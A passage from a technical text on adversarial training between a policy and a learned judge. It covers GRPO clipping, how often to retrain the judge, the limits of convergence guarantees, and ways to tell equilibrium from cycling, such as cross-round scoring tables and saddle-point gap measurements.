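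Clipping limits some of these movements. GRPO, for example, stops pushing an answer's probability further in the same direction once that probability has changed by a set ratio within a batch. Updates close to an equilibrium may be too small to trigger the limit, in which case clipping doesn't affect local stability. Further away, clipping changes both the size and direction of the average update, because it affects only some answers.

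Retraining the judge from scratch removes the lag that causes the circle in the one-parameter game. Suppose that in each round the judge moves fully to its best response between −1 and 1, and the policy then takes one step of 0.1. The policy goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.8, and so on until it is within a step of zero. The guarantee by Jin and colleagues covers this procedure even if each retraining produces different weights, because it requires only that the judge's payoff be nearly optimal. It no longer applies if the policy takes thousands of steps before the next retraining. A developer who retrains only occasionally can stay closer to the guarantee's conditions by limiting the policy's KL divergence from the previous round's policy.

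The guarantee also does not cover judges that retrain for accuracy, because their game with the policy is general-sum. Training in such a game can converge to the wrong point, as it does with the linear judge of Gauthier and colleagues.

The guarantees for Self-Play with Adversarial Critic, Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization and the penalty methods of Shen and colleagues don't cover two networks that alternate single gradient steps estimated from samples.

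Some guarantees require drawing a policy at random from all the training rounds. If training goes in cycles, that policy can be worse than its average score suggests. In the one-parameter game, $\theta$ averages zero over a full loop, so the mixture scores the same as the expert under every linear judge, even though half its answers are too long and half are too short. For neural networks, averaging the weights instead is no safer. Hsieh and colleagues show an example where the averages converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium.

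### Telling convergence from cycling

Loss curves are a poor guide to whether training has reached an equilibrium. In the one-parameter cycle, the policy's lead $\phi\theta$ alternates in sign and averages about zero over a loop, which is also its value at equilibrium, so a smoothed curve would look flat throughout. Most training runs also lower the learning rate towards the end, which stops both players whether or not they have reached an equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues say that no metric reliably detects a failure to converge in high-dimensional problems.

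A developer can learn more by saving the policy and judge from each round and scoring every policy with every judge. The table shows the results for the alternating cycle without penalties, starting from $\theta=1$ and $\phi=0$. Each entry is the policy's lead over the expert, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Policy from round | Judge from round 16 | Judge from round 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
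| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | −1 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | −1 | 1 |

The judge from round 16 ranks the policy from round 32 first, while the judge from round 47 ranks that policy last and the one from round 0 first. By round 63, the policy has returned to where it started. If the run were converging, later judges would rank the policies more and more alike, and successive policies would differ less and less.

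With real reward models, raw scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because each judge has its own scale and arbitrary constant. The developer should measure how much higher each policy scores than the same set of expert answers, then divide the difference by the spread of that judge's scores on the set. Judges trained on the same data with different random seeds will also disagree somewhat, and training several for one round shows how much disagreement to expect by chance.

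If an old policy beats the newest one under the newest judge, training may be cycling, or the policy may have become worse. Cycling is more likely if the policy's KL divergence from an early round repeatedly rises and falls. Halving both learning rates in the one-parameter game doubles the number of rounds in a loop, so a second run at half the rates can test whether the pattern comes from the players' interaction.

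The developer can also measure how far a pair is from a saddle point. This takes two new training runs, one for a policy against the current judge and one for a judge against the current policy. In a zero-sum game, the distance is

$$\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}U(\pi_t,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ again denotes the judge's parameters. It is zero only at a saddle point. In the one-parameter game with both parameters limited to the range from −1 to 1, a cycle that stays just inside that range keeps the gap between about 1 and 1.4. With penalties, the corresponding gap shrinks towards zero. Real training runs may miss the best opponent, so they tend to underestimate the gap. In a general-sum game, the developer can instead record how much each player improves its own objective by retraining against the other.

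A large gap doesn't always mean that training has failed. At a local minimax point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, a policy trained against the frozen judge can improve its payoff by moving away from the point, as with the payoff $\theta^2-5\theta\phi+\phi^2$. When the policy leads, a better test is to change it slightly, refit the judge, and compare the policy's payoff with its value before the change. If small changes in many directions, including the direction of the policy's own gradient update, never improve that payoff, the policy is probably close to a local optimum of the game in which it leads.
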